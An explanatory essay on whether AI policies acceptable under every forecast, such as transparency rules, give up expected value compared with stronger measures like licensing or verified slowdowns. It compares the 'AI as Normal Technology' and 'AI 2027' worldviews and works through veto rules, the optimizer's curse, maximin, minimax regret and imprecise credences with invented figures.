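# Do AI policies that every forecast supports give up expected value?

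## Rival forecasts of AI and the search for measures that suit them all

AI policy covers the laws, standards and public spending by which people try to shape artificial intelligence and its effects. The people who work on it disagree about how fast AI will advance, how dangerous it will become, and what anyone can do about it. A connected set of beliefs on these questions is called a worldview, and it usually determines which policies a person finds sensible or reckless. Many policy writers therefore look for measures that people can support whichever forecast they hold, often called "robust" or "no-regret" measures. The standard example is a rule requiring AI companies to publish their safety practices. Critics reply that a measure everyone can accept probably doesn't do very much.

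### Two worldviews

In "AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy over decades, because someone has to turn each new method into a product, people have to adopt the product, and firms then have to reorganise around it, all of which takes time. Electricity took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners had to redesign their factories first. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but that use came to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor regard superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), as usually conceived, as incoherent, and they worry more about what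 people will do with AI, with risks such as terrorism, cyberattacks, inequality and concentrated power. They favour resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They reject nonproliferation, which means limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI, for instance through licences or bans on open models (models that anyone may download and run). In 2026, in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected the effects to arrive over "decades, not months or years".

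Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors gave the rival worldview its best-known statement in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, also from April 2025. They predict that superhuman AI will have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did, mainly because AI will do AI research. In their scenario, a fictional leading company first uses AI to make algorithmic progress 50% faster, and each better model then speeds up work on the next. Over the course of 2027, the systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming all humans at all tasks, though the authors thought the pace could plausibly be about five times slower or faster. People who hold this worldview fear that humans will lose control of such systems or that a tiny group will own them, and some would accept strict central control over who builds them. The year in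 the title was the authors' single most likely date, and their medians were later. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay by members of both camps, gives their medians for AI that can do virtually everything top humans can as 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Eli Lifland and 2033 for Thomas Larsen. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

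New models are unlikely to settle the dispute quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in September 2025 that a breakthrough the next day should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, because they expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing fast. Both camps expect something like a run of impressive models, but they disagree about what will happen after that.

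### Agreement on action without agreement on the future

Narayanan and Kapoor think, with good reason, that a compromise between the two camps' policies won't work. Licences and bans on open models might help to contain a superintelligence, but they would also concentrate the market, which worsens the risks if AI is a normal technology. Open models spread power and defensive tools more widely, but if superintelligence is possible, they might put it beyond anyone's control. A policy that does half of each would therefore increase the risks that each camp fears.

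The two camps can look for measures that each wants for its own reasons, without either having to convert the other. Someone who expects AI to automate AI research wants a transparency law because secret self-improvement would leave no time for oversight. Someone who expects slow diffusion can want the same law because it produces evidence about how AI fails and who misuses it. In their joint essay in Asterisk, the two camps call many actions "sensible in any possible future world", though they still disagree about which world is coming. Narayanan and Kapoor go further in AI as Normal Technology and treat common ground on policy as more important than agreement in beliefs.

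Conversely, people can share much of a forecast and still want different policies. Dean Ball, an analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation, was the main staff writer on the White House's AI Action Plan. In September 2025 he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at upwards of 80%, maybe 90%. On that number alone, he is much closer to Kokotajlo than to Narayanan. But he thinks AI is unlikely to turn on humanity by itself, expects the physical world to absorb AI slowly, and considers most proposed regulation premature.

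### Four things people mean by "robust"

Narayanan and Kapoor ask policymakers to favor robustness, meaning policies that "remain helpful, or at least not harmful" if the assumptions behind them turn out wrong. Being helpful and not being harmful are different standards, and people use "robustness" for at least two more.

- Helpful under every worldview. The measure does some good whichever forecast proves right. Transparency rules and whistleblower protections are the usual candidates.
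- Harmful under none. This lets in more. Research on controlling a superintelligence might achieve nothing at all if AI stays normal, but beyond its cost it would hurt nobody.
- Best in the worst case. Here one compares the worst outcome of each action and takes the least bad, a rule that decision theorists call maximin. Someone for whom the worst outcome is a loss of control over superintelligence could arrive at strict licensing this way, even while granting that licences do damage if AI is normal. So a person can call licensing robust in this sense while another person rules it out because it is harmful under one worldview.
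- Good enough in most cases. One sets a threshold and picks the action that clears it across the widest range of plausible futures, accepting that it may fail badly in a few. This makes more sense with hundreds of futures than with two.

A robust measure, unless qualified, is one that helps, or at least does no harm, under every worldview being considered. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend measures that are not robust. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they sort resilience policies into four groups and call three of them "no regret". The fourth group includes releasing models openly and having several regulators, possibly competing, instead of one. They say these policies would help if AI is normal but might make a superintelligence harder to control. They still recommend them, cautiously and with readiness to change course. Adopting such a policy is a worldview-specific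 bet, meaning an action with large value under one worldview and little, no or negative value under others.

### Ball's caution and Alexander's complaint

Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Ball, summed up his advice as pursuing "robust" interventions "we're unlikely to regret". Ball similarly told 80,000 Hours that small things are fine now, but "you can't take big ambitious steps yet". He worries that path dependency, the tendency of early rules to set the course of later ones, could lock society into an arrangement nobody would have chosen.

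Ball's example is AI that learns new skills on the job. He thinks governance would barely change if developers achieved this by giving models a vastly larger working memory, but the risks would be of a different kind if a model could rewrite its own parameters as it works. He doesn't want a law that assumes either approach. He would bet in financial markets on a picture of the future that he was 60% or 70% confident in, but he doesn't think that is confident enough to impose policy on everybody else.

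Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, has the opposite worry. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), he complains that existing suggestions are all things like "regulate a little more", "regulate a little less" or reacting as events come up. "This won't be enough", he writes. He thinks events may move too fast, and that governments cannot regulate or react well without knowing what they are aiming for. He prefers Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a joint American and Chinese regime over AI.

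Ball and Alexander don't strictly contradict each other, because big steps could be premature and small steps insufficient at the same time. Ball also expects the easy agreement to end, and says that at some point the question will be whether to have more safety or more acceleration. Alexander acknowledges that his complaint depends on his forecast, and says he is "wrong about everything" if AI is only on course for a few pleasant innovations in the 2040s.

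### Credence and expected value

Weighing Ball's advice against Alexander's takes some way of combining what an action does under one worldview with what it does under another. The standard tool is expected value. It needs a credence for each worldview, meaning the probability a person gives to that worldview being right. One multiplies the action's value under each worldview by the credence in that worldview, and adds up the results:

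expected value = (credence in worldview 1 × value under worldview 1) + (credence in worldview 2 × value under worldview 2) + …

Take two measures with invented values, in arbitrary units, where doing nothing counts as zero.

| Measure | Value if AI is normal | Value if superintelligence comes | Expected value at 20% credence in superintelligence | Expected value at 30% credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
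| Transparency rule | +10 | +10 | 10 | 10 |
| Strict licences | −20 | +100 | 4 | 16 |

At 20% credence, the licences have an expected value of 0.8 × (−20) + 0.2 × 100 = 4. At 30%, their expected value is 0.7 × (−20) + 0.3 × 100 = 16. The two measures have equal expected value at a credence of 25%.

The transparency rule has positive expected value at any credence, so a person at 1% and a person at 99% can both vote for it despite disagreeing about the future. But whether the rule is the best option still depends on the credence, and the two people disagree about that as much as before.

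### An argument in two parts

Alexander's complaint generalises into a two-part argument against the search for robust measures. The selection claim is that requiring measures to be acceptable under every worldview selects weak ones, which achieve little compared with the best action under some particular worldview. The loss claim is that choosing those measures therefore gives up expected value.

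The "therefore" is unjustified, because the selection claim can be true when the loss claim is false. In the table, anyone who insists on a measure that both camps accept gets the 10 and turns away the possible 100, as the selection claim says. But at a credence of 20%, the licences have an expected value of only 4, so choosing the weak measure loses nothing in expectation. At 30%, it loses 6 units.

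Besides credence, the result depends heavily on the −20, the damage that licences do if AI turns out normal. Alexander writes that in such a world "none of this really matters one way or the other", which suggests a figure near zero, although the same post blames attempts to stop technological progress for poverty and mass death. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that drastic interventions aimed at superintelligence would make things much worse in a normal world. If the figure is zero, licences beat the transparency rule at any credence above 10%, but if it is −60, they need about 44%. Narayanan and Kapoor would also dispute the +100, because they argue that nonproliferation creates single points of failure and worsens AI risks in the long run. If they are right about both figures, licences do worse than the transparency rule at every credence. Wiblin made a related complaint in the 80,000 Hours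 interview. He said people argue at enormous length about how likely rogue AI is, and he wished for more discussion of which response would help if the threat were real, with downsides that doubters could accept.

The claim that these policies give up expected value also assumes that the stronger measure could be adopted. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that even the relatively easy measures will be a huge challenge in practice, and that if those fail there is little hope for the radical ones. Forgoing a law that could not pass loses no expected value. The two kinds of measure also don't always compete. If a government can adopt a transparency rule and also fund a measure that only one worldview favours, supporting the rule takes nothing away from the other measure. The loss arises when there isn't enough money, time or political attention for both.

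Narayanan and Kapoor make a more basic objection: nobody can do this calculation for AI risk. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they say that a grounded probability comes either from a record of similar past events, as with car insurance, or from a precise model, as with poker. AI risk has neither, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The effects of policies are also uncertain, including whether they would help or harm. And some harms are hard to quantify, such as the harm to a liberal democracy of restricting people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people reject.

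Ball's defence of caution differs from Narayanan and Kapoor's. When Wiblin asked him whether holding back maximises expected value because of the risk of being mistaken, Ball answered "Yeah, exactly", though he agreed that he was also reluctant to force his views on others. Ball accepts expected value as a test and thinks caution passes it, while Narayanan and Kapoor think the test is unusable, so a good argument against one defence may not refute the other.

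Their objection has force, but using the table doesn't require an exact credence, only a view about whether it is above or below 25%, and many people have such a view. The calculation can give each of them a clear answer, but it can't settle the matter between them when their estimates differ by orders of magnitude, because those estimates will often fall on both sides of 25%.

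## Why universal acceptability tends to select weak measures

People whose credences fall on opposite sides of 25% can still act together by using a veto rule that ignores credences. They list the worldviews they want to take seriously and allow only actions that are no worse than doing nothing under each of them. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to this rule in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, where they ask policymakers to prefer policies acceptable to people with a wide range of values.

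The selection claim rests partly on a short proof. Let W be the set of worldviews, and let v(a, w) be the value of action a under worldview w, with doing nothing at zero. The permitted actions are

P(W) = {a : v(a, w) ≥ 0 for every w in W}

Each extra worldview adds a condition to those an action must already meet, so the permitted set can only shrink or stay the same. Every permitted action was also available without the rule, so the best permitted action can't have a higher expected value than the best action overall, whatever credences a person uses to compare them. The gap between the two is the expected value given up for robustness.

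The proof does not show that the rule gives up any expected value, or that the surviving actions are weak. It would hold even if the rule removed only foolish ideas. To conclude that the rule tends to select weak measures, we need a further premise, that strong actions usually have large effects of uncertain sign. Nonproliferation fits this description. Restricting AI to a few developers might help to contain a superintelligence, but, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, it would also leave many applications running on the same few models. Attackers could then exploit one flaw everywhere, as the worms that targeted Microsoft Windows did in the 2000s. Only researchers at a few companies would have the deep access that safety research needs. The benefit and the harm both come from having few developers, so a stricter policy increases both.

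Political scientists found a similar pattern in treaties. In 1980 Arild Underdal proposed a "law of the least ambitious program", which Hovi and Sprinz (2006) quote and criticise in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*. If states can act only by agreement among all the significant parties, and judge a measure only on its own merits, then "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". Unlike those states, which can block a treaty, a worldview has a veto only if people choose to give it one. People do seem inclined to grant vetoes that the rules don't require. In a database of international environmental regimes, unanimity or consensus was the formal decision rule in 47% of cases, but the rule in practice in 79%.

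### A restriction in measured doses

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government can restrict AI development at any strength x from 0 (no restriction) to 1 (the strictest option). In world A, where AI is very dangerous, the restriction is worth 10x. In world B, where AI is normal, it is worth x − 2x². A light restriction does a little good in world B, perhaps by making companies more careful, but the harm grows with the square of the strength and cancels the benefit at x = 0.5. The veto rule therefore caps the restriction at 0.5.

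For a person with credence p in world A, the expected value is

EV(x) = 10px + (1 − p)(x − 2x²)

The expected value is highest at x = (1 + 9p) / (4(1 − p)), or at full strength (x = 1) if the formula gives more than 1. At 20% credence (p = 0.2), for example, the expected value is 2.8x − 1.6x², which peaks at x = 0.875.

| Credence in world A | Best dose | Expected value at best dose | Best expected value under the veto rule | Loss |
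|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.28 | none |
| 20% | 0.875 | 1.225 | 1.0 | 18% |
| 50% | 1 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 44% |

At a credence of 5%, the cap makes no difference because this person wants a dose below 0.5. The cap starts to lower expected value when the credence rises above one in eleven, or about 9%.

The loss never exceeds half here, because a government can cut the restriction to half strength and keep half of its benefit in world A. Many policies can't be scaled down this way. If a government had to choose between full strength and nothing, a person at 20% credence would put the expected value of full strength at 1.2, and the veto rule would forfeit all of it. A ban on open models may be all-or-nothing in this way, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

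The cap also doesn't depend on how much the restriction is worth in world A (it would still be 0.5 if 10x became 1,000x) or on how much credence the objecting worldview gets. If the person at 20% moves one percentage point of credence from world B to a world C, where the restriction is worth x − 4x², the cap drops to 0.25. Their best dose hardly changes, from 0.875 to 0.864, but their loss from the cap rises from 18% to about 51%, mostly because of a worldview they consider 99% likely to be wrong.

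Other worldviews can be added without ruling out any more policies. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, proves that a new veto player whose preferences lie between those of the existing ones removes no options, a result he calls absorption. In the dose example, anyone whose valuation is a weighted average of worlds A and B will accept whatever both accept, because an average of two non-negative numbers can't be negative. Adding a hundred such worldviews therefore leaves the cap at 0.5. The cap depends on how hostile the most hostile worldview is, so choosing which worldviews get a veto determines much of the policy.

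### When robustness costs nothing

Some strong actions are good whichever forecast is right. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the long-standing argument that governments massively underinvest in pandemic prevention, and say that defences against existing bioterrorism will also work against bioterrorists who use AI. Both people who expect AI to make such attacks far easier and people who think it adds little to what is already on the internet can support a very large programme of this kind, so the veto rule allows it at full strength.

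Sometimes the ambitious option is the only one that every party accepts. Hovi and Sprinz describe a case with three parties and three proposed reforms. One party prefers the most ambitious reform to the status quo, but prefers the status quo to the two milder reforms. If the other parties also prefer the ambitious reform to the status quo, it is the likely outcome. AI policy could produce such a case. An official who worries about a rival country might reject a modest limit on her own country's AI companies, yet accept a much stricter limit that both countries obey and can verify.

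Robustness also gives up no expected value when worldviews agree on the sign of an effect and differ only on its size. If the restriction were worth 10x in world A and x in world B, believers in either would want full strength. But those values leave out the restriction's cost, which can turn a disagreement about size into one about sign. If the full restriction costs 3 units, it is worth 7 in world A and −2 in world B, so believers in world B would again veto it.

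If "doing nothing" means keeping existing policy, the veto rule protects whatever is already there, strong or weak. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have blocked the sanctions on Iraq in 1990, but once they were in force, Hovi and Sprinz note, any permanent member could block their removal. In a country that already has export controls on hardware, which Narayanan and Kapoor count as nonproliferation, a veto rule would keep those controls for as long as one worldview judged repeal harmful.

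Finally, Underdal's law applies to measures that parties judge one at a time. A dose of 0.875 leaves world B worse off by about 0.66. If the government packages it with something worth 0.7 in world B and nothing in world A, perhaps public computing power for small firms, the package passes. People who believe in world B would prefer the computing power alone, so the deal works only if they can't get it separately. European governments did something similar in the 1980s over limits on pollution from large power plants. Britain, the most reluctant member, had a veto. The others compensated Britain's allies until Britain was the only one still opposed, and it gave way.

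### Measures that compete and measures that don't

Supporting robust measures is very different from supporting only robust measures. At 30% credence in superintelligence, the strict licences from the earlier table have an expected value of 16, compared with 10 for the transparency rule, so a government that can adopt only one loses 6 by choosing the rule. If it can adopt both, and neither changes what the other does, the two together are worth 26, and insisting on robust measures alone loses 16.

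Most real cases lie in between. A campaign for a transparency rule might make licences less likely to pass by drawing attention away from them. Leaving aside any effect on what becomes possible later, securing the rule is worthwhile unless it lowers the chance of licences by more than 62.5 percentage points (10 divided by 16). Few people would claim an effect that large. At 50% credence, though, the licences are worth 40, and a drop of 25 points would cancel the gain. Someone who is fairly sure that superintelligence is coming therefore has more reason to worry about distraction than someone who only thinks it possible.

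One measure can also raise the value of another. A regulator can't license developers it doesn't know about, so a rule requiring companies to report large training projects would make a licensing system work better. Judging the reporting rule by itself would undervalue it.

The complaint about robust measures tends to run together cheapness, weakness and lack of controversy. A cheap measure takes little money or political effort. A weak one has small effects even under the worldview most favourable to it. An uncontroversial one is harmful under no worldview. These often come apart:

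- A company that releases a model openly spends very little on the release itself, but the two camps expect large effects of opposite sign. The release is cheap, strong and controversial.
- A very large pandemic programme is strong and expensive, but no worldview about AI gives a reason to think it harmful.
- The ESIGN Act of 2000 gave electronic signatures legal force in the United States. It needed no great public spending, and Narayanan and Kapoor call it instrumental in the growth of e-commerce.
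- A rule that treats all AI in insurance as high-risk would burden a program that reads scanned forms as well as one that decides claims. People could fight hard over the part about scanned forms for almost no gain in safety.

The veto rule screens out measures only for being controversial, so it favors weak measures only to the extent that strong ones are controversial. Strong measures are generally controversial in nonproliferation but not in pandemic prevention.

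### The optimizer's curse

A defender of robust measures can accept this arithmetic and still distrust the result, because the expected value that robustness gives up is the difference between two estimates, and the higher one is probably too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this happens even when each estimate is right on average. The option with the highest estimate tends to be one that has been overestimated, so whoever picks it should expect it to do worse than estimated.

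In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and the errors in their estimated values have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so choosing that option leads to an average disappointment of 0.85. The disappointment shrinks as the real differences between options grow. According to Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their paper, it averages 0.54 when the true values are 1 apart and 0.07 when they are 3 apart, while the chance of picking the best option rises from 33% to 73% and then 98%. An error in their original simulation had put the average disappointment for a gap of 1 at 0.22, so disappointment falls more slowly than they first reported.

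Thin evidence makes the problem much worse. The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), simulated a charity evaluator choosing among 30 programmes, half "grounded" and half "speculative". Both kinds were equally good on average, but the errors in the speculative estimates were four times as large. A speculative programme ranked first 93% of the time, usually wrongly. An evaluator who chose only among the grounded programmes saved nearly twice as many lives.

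Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards a prior guess, meaning what one would have expected before doing the analysis:

corrected value = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior guess

α = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true values)²)

In titotal's simulation, α is 0.8 for grounded programmes and 0.2 for speculative ones. With those values and a prior guess of zero, the estimates would fall from 10 to 8 for the transparency rule and from 16 to 3.2 for the licences. The apparent loss of 6 from preferring the transparency rule would become a gain of 4.8. The two measures would be equal if α for the licences were 0.5, meaning that the errors are as widely spread as the true values.

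So the reply can reverse the choice, but only when the estimates differ enough in reliability. If α is 0.8 for both measures, the licences still win by 12.8 to 8, and the loss shrinks from the measured 6 to a real 4.8. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) draws the same distinction for companies that test several versions of a product. It separates the overestimate of the winner from regret, which is how much worse the winner truly is than the best version available. Regret depends only on which version the company picks. In the paper's simulations, picking the version with the highest raw estimate was the best way to keep regret low whenever the versions really differed, even though that estimate was biased upwards.

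α depends on the ratio of the two spreads, so greater uncertainty alone doesn't put AI policy with titotal's speculative programmes. Estimates for strict licences surely have larger errors than estimates for a transparency rule, but the true values of strong measures also vary more, since such measures can do a great deal of good or harm. If both spreads are four times as large, the discount is the same. The same reasoning applies to a commenter on *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions*, who worried about funders comparing AI safety research with cash transfers because the value of the research is so much more uncertain. Nobody has a record of past superintelligence policies from which to measure either spread, and titotal finds the correction hard to apply even to charities, so the size of the discount is a judgement call, much like the credence it is supposed to correct.

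Uncertainty about the credence is not a reason for caution in this calculation. The person at 20% in the dose example might think the right figure is equally likely to be 10% or 30%. A dose of 0.875 is worth 0.28 at 10% and 2.17 at 30%, which averages to the same 1.225 as before, while the capped dose still averages 1.0. A reason to think that 20% is too high would change the answer. If the right figure is 10%, the capped dose is worth 0.50, clearly more than 0.28. People who design strict measures do tend to have high credences in the worlds that would justify them, which is some reason to suspect a bias, but people who design the objections tend to have low ones.

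The veto rule also depends on estimates. A measure can pass because nobody has noticed the harm it does, so the robust measure that looks best is likely to be overestimated too, though probably by less if its effects are small.

Even where the curse is severe, it supports lowering the dose more than it supports a veto. *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2017) studies decisions that guard against the worst case within some distance of an estimated model. In an investment example, a small amount of this caution cut the variance of the results by 42% and expected utility by 0.07%. Caution rarely improved the average result, with a gain of 1.1% in an example with breast cancer data and none at any level of caution in the investment example. Too much caution made the decisions overly pessimistic. The dose example is much the same. At 20%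 credence, lowering the dose from 0.875 to 0.8 reduces expected value by 0.7% and the harm in world B by 27%. Lowering it to 0.5, as the veto rule requires, removes the harm but reduces expected value by 18%.

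## How maximin, regret and expected value rank the same actions

A veto rule is one way to choose policies without first agreeing on how likely each forecast is. Decision theorists have developed several others since the 1940s, and these favour modest measures less often than one might expect.

Suppose there are three possible worlds. In the normal world, AI develops much as electricity did. In the gradual world, it advances steadily and brings serious risks. In the superintelligence world, superintelligence arrives soon. A government can pass a transparency rule, promote the wide release of open models, or join a verified slowdown, in which the leading AI countries agree to develop AI more slowly and let inspectors check that they do. The table gives invented values for each action, measured as gains over doing nothing.

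| Action | Normal | Gradual | Superintelligence | Expected value | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency rule | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 57 |
| Wide release | 6 | 1 | −10 | 1.3 | −10 | 70 |
| Verified slowdown | −8 | 5 | 60 | 9.5 | −8 | 14 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

The expected values assume credences of 50% in the normal world, 30% in the gradual world and 20% in the superintelligence world. An action's regret in a world is how far it falls short of the best action there.

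The transparency rule is better than doing nothing in all three worlds, which decision theorists call dominance. The economist Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, calls it "close to universally accepted" that choices should respect dominance. None of the decision rules below ranks doing nothing above the transparency rule, but they differ on whether to do more than adopt it.

At these credences the slowdown has by far the highest expected value. If the normal and gradual worlds keep their 5 to 3 ratio, wide release has the highest expected value up to a credence in superintelligence of about 9.4%, and the slowdown has the highest above that. The transparency rule never comes first at this ratio, though it beats the slowdown below about 9%. Someone with a 5% credence in superintelligence who chooses transparency gives up 1 unit of expected value, and someone at 20% gives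 up 7. Transparency comes first only for people with a different mix of beliefs, such as 70% in the gradual world, 30% in the normal world and 0% in superintelligence.

### Maximin and minimax regret

The statistician Abraham Wald wanted a rule for cases where nobody knows the probabilities. His 1950 book called it "a reasonable solution" to such problems to guard against the worst result. Stated for gains, this is maximin:

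choose the action a that maximises min over w of v(a, w)

where v(a, w) is again the value of action a in world w. The worst cases are 2 for the transparency rule, −10 for wide release and −8 for the slowdown, so maximin favours transparency. The 60 in the table has no influence on this, and would have none if it were 6,000. Wald took the idea from two-player games, where it makes sense to prepare for the worst because the opponent is trying to bring it about. Nobody is choosing the future of AI to thwart a particular government's policy.

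Leonard Savage, another statistician, reviewed Wald's book in 1951 and called this form of the rule "ultrapessimistic". He preferred to measure losses against what one could have achieved in each world, which gives minimax regret:

choose the action a that minimises max over w of [ max over b of v(b, w) − v(a, w) ]

Under minimax regret, the choice is the slowdown. Its largest regret is 14, the amount by which it falls short of wide release in the normal world, while the transparency rule falls 57 short of the best option in the superintelligence world. Savage suggested minimax regret for groups whose members hold different beliefs, because it keeps the largest loss, as judged by any member, as small as possible. In this table, the slowdown is the most drastic option even though it is the compromise. People who believe in the normal world would dispute the slowdown's value of 60 in the superintelligence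 world, and the slowdown would lose to transparency if that value fell below 17.

Disputing the credence would not help them, because minimax regret doesn't use one. The slowdown ranks first whether the chance of superintelligence is 20% or one in a million, as long as superintelligence is on the list of worlds. Savage made a similar complaint that maximin can lead people to ignore any amount of evidence. Manski found that in medical decisions, the maximin choice commonly doesn't depend on the results of a randomised trial, while minimax regret comes close to choosing whichever treatment did better. But minimax regret may have the same flaw as maximin. Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, notes that Giovanni Parmigiani made this criticism in 1992. In the table, evidence against superintelligence doesn't change either rule's choice until it rules that world out.

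Herman Chernoff raised another objection to minimax regret in 1954. Suppose someone proposes a crash programme to put AI into every workplace and drop all safety rules, worth 70 in the normal world, nothing in the gradual world and −200 in the superintelligence world. Its expected value is −5 and its largest regret is 260, so no rule here would recommend it. But adding it to the list raises the regret of every other action in the normal world. The largest regrets become 68 for transparency, 70 for wide release and 78 for the slowdown, so the minimax-regret choice switches from the slowdown to transparency. Manski doesn't think this discredits the rule, since a unique minimax-regret choice is never dominated. The weakness is more serious in politics, because lobbyists could change the outcome by proposing policies they have no hope of getting adopted.

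### The reference point

Maximin favoured the transparency rule only because the table counts gains over doing nothing. Someone who fears bad outcomes might care more about how things turn out in total. Suppose that existing policy leads to 0 in the normal world, −10 in the gradual world and −100 in the superintelligence world. Adding the gains gives these totals:

| Action | Normal | Gradual | Superintelligence | Worst case |
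|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency rule | 2 | −7 | −97 | −97 |
| Wide release | 6 | −9 | −110 | −110 |
| Verified slowdown | −8 | −5 | −40 | −40 |
| Do nothing | 0 | −10 | −100 | −100 |

Maximin now favours the slowdown, and it would do so even if the superintelligence world were much less bad. With the other figures unchanged, it favours the slowdown as long as existing policy would leave people more than 11 units worse off in that world than in the normal one.

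An optimist can use the same rule to reach the opposite policy. If existing policy leads to 0, 10 and 50, because faster progress brings greater benefits, the normal world becomes the worst one, and wide release has the best worst case, at 6. Expected value and minimax regret rank the actions as before in all these versions, because adding the same amount to every action's value in a world doesn't change the differences between them.

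The preference for weak measures therefore comes from demanding that a policy do no harm relative to the status quo, not from caution itself. Someone who thinks the status quo leads to disaster can want the slowdown out of caution. The veto rule from the dose example also measures harm relative to the status quo, so it could cap a restriction that this person considers essential.

It is also hard to say what "doing nothing" means for AI, as a reader pointed out in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. In climate policy, analysts can describe fairly clearly what would happen if nobody tried to cut emissions. But AI companies already try to make their systems controllable, because customers want products that do as they are told. The camps disagree about how much safety that would deliver without new laws, so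 a policy that does no harm relative to one camp's baseline might do a lot of harm relative to the other's.

### Good enough in most worlds

Around 2000, Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed a method called robust decision making. They designed it for deep uncertainty, a situation in which people cannot agree on the probabilities, or on the model that links actions to outcomes. Analysts use a computer to generate many plausible futures and test strategies in all of them. One early study compared climate policies across 1,611 combinations of assumptions. The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough*, examine the decision rule that often goes with the method, known as robust satisficing:

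choose the action a that maximises μ({w : v(a, w) ≥ t})

Here t is the threshold for a good enough result and μ measures the size of a set of worlds. If each of the three worlds counts once and the threshold is a gain of 2, transparency clears it in all three worlds, the slowdown in two and wide release in one. If the threshold is 5, the slowdown clears it in two worlds, wide release in one and transparency in none, so the choice of threshold largely determines which policy is chosen.

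RAND's researchers usually define "good enough" as small regret, without a general account of how small. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer an absolute threshold. Under a regret threshold, adding an option can change which of the others pass, which is the weakness Chernoff pointed out. A regret threshold also fits catastrophes badly, because people would call a runaway greenhouse effect that made the planet uninhabitable a catastrophe even if they learned that no policy could have prevented it. With the totals above and an absolute threshold of −50, transparency and wide release fail in the superintelligence world. The slowdown passes in all three worlds, so robust satisficing supports it, even though it is the strongest measure considered.

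Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether the method avoids probabilities, as it was meant to. Counting each world once gives the same answer as treating the worlds as equally likely and maximising the chance of a good enough result. The answer also depends on how finely the worlds are divided. Suppose an analyst splits the normal world into three, according to whether AI spreads like electricity, the internet or the car, with the same values in each. With a threshold of 5, wide release is now good enough in three of the five worlds and the slowdown in two, so the method favours wide release. The split adds no information about AI, but it gives the normal world more weight, much as raising its probability would.

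### Credences that cover a range

Many people would refuse to give a single probability for superintelligence but would accept a range, such as 5% to 30%. Philosophers call this an imprecise credence. The table shows the expected values at four probabilities of superintelligence, with the probabilities of the other two worlds still in a 5 to 3 ratio.

| Credence in superintelligence | Transparency rule | Wide release | Verified slowdown |
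|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.41 | 3.42 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 2.44 | 2.71 | 3.19 |
| 20% | 2.50 | 1.30 | 9.50 |
| 30% | 2.56 | −0.11 | 15.81 |

In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the best-known rule for such cases. For a set C of probability distributions, it is

choose the action a that maximises min over p in C of Σ p(w) v(a, w)

or in words, judge each action by its lowest expected value across the set. Part of the motivation was a puzzle about urns. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on the known urn, whichever colour wins, and no single credence about the unknown urn explains that. The rule does explain it. A $100 bet on red is worth $50 on average with the known urn, but its lowest expected value with the unknown one is $0, since there may be no red balls in it.

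Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet five conditions behaves as if following this rule. The most distinctive is aversion to uncertainty, which requires a person who is indifferent between two gambles to find a mixture of them at least as good as either. If the set contains only one distribution, the rule is ordinary expected value.

For someone whose credence ranges from 5% to 30%, the lowest expected values are 2.41 for transparency, −0.11 for wide release and 0.03 for the slowdown, so the rule favours transparency. This is a better argument for the robust measure than plain maximin. Transparency isn't the best action at any credence in the range, but it does tolerably well throughout, while the other two each do badly at one end.

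But the argument depends on where the range begins and ends. The slowdown wins by 3.19 to 2.44 if the range starts at 10%, but wide release wins if it runs from 1% to 5%. Someone who can't choose between 10% and 20% may find it no easier to say whether the range should start at 5% or at 10%, and the result here depends on that choice.

Other rules for imprecise credences give other answers:

- One can allow any action that has the highest expected value at some credence in the range. This permits wide release and the slowdown but, oddly, forbids the transparency rule, which never comes first.
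- One can forbid an action only if a single alternative beats it at every credence in the range. This permits all three.
- One can average each action's lowest and highest expected values, with some weight on each. The slowdown wins once the highest value gets more than about 15% of the weight.

In *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, a preference is objectively rational if it holds under every distribution in the set, and subjectively rational if it follows from comparing the lowest expected values. With the range of 5% to 30%, it is objectively rational to prefer transparency to doing nothing, and also to prefer the slowdown to doing nothing, though only just. No preference among transparency, wide release and the slowdown holds across the whole range, so preferring transparency to the other two is only subjectively rational.

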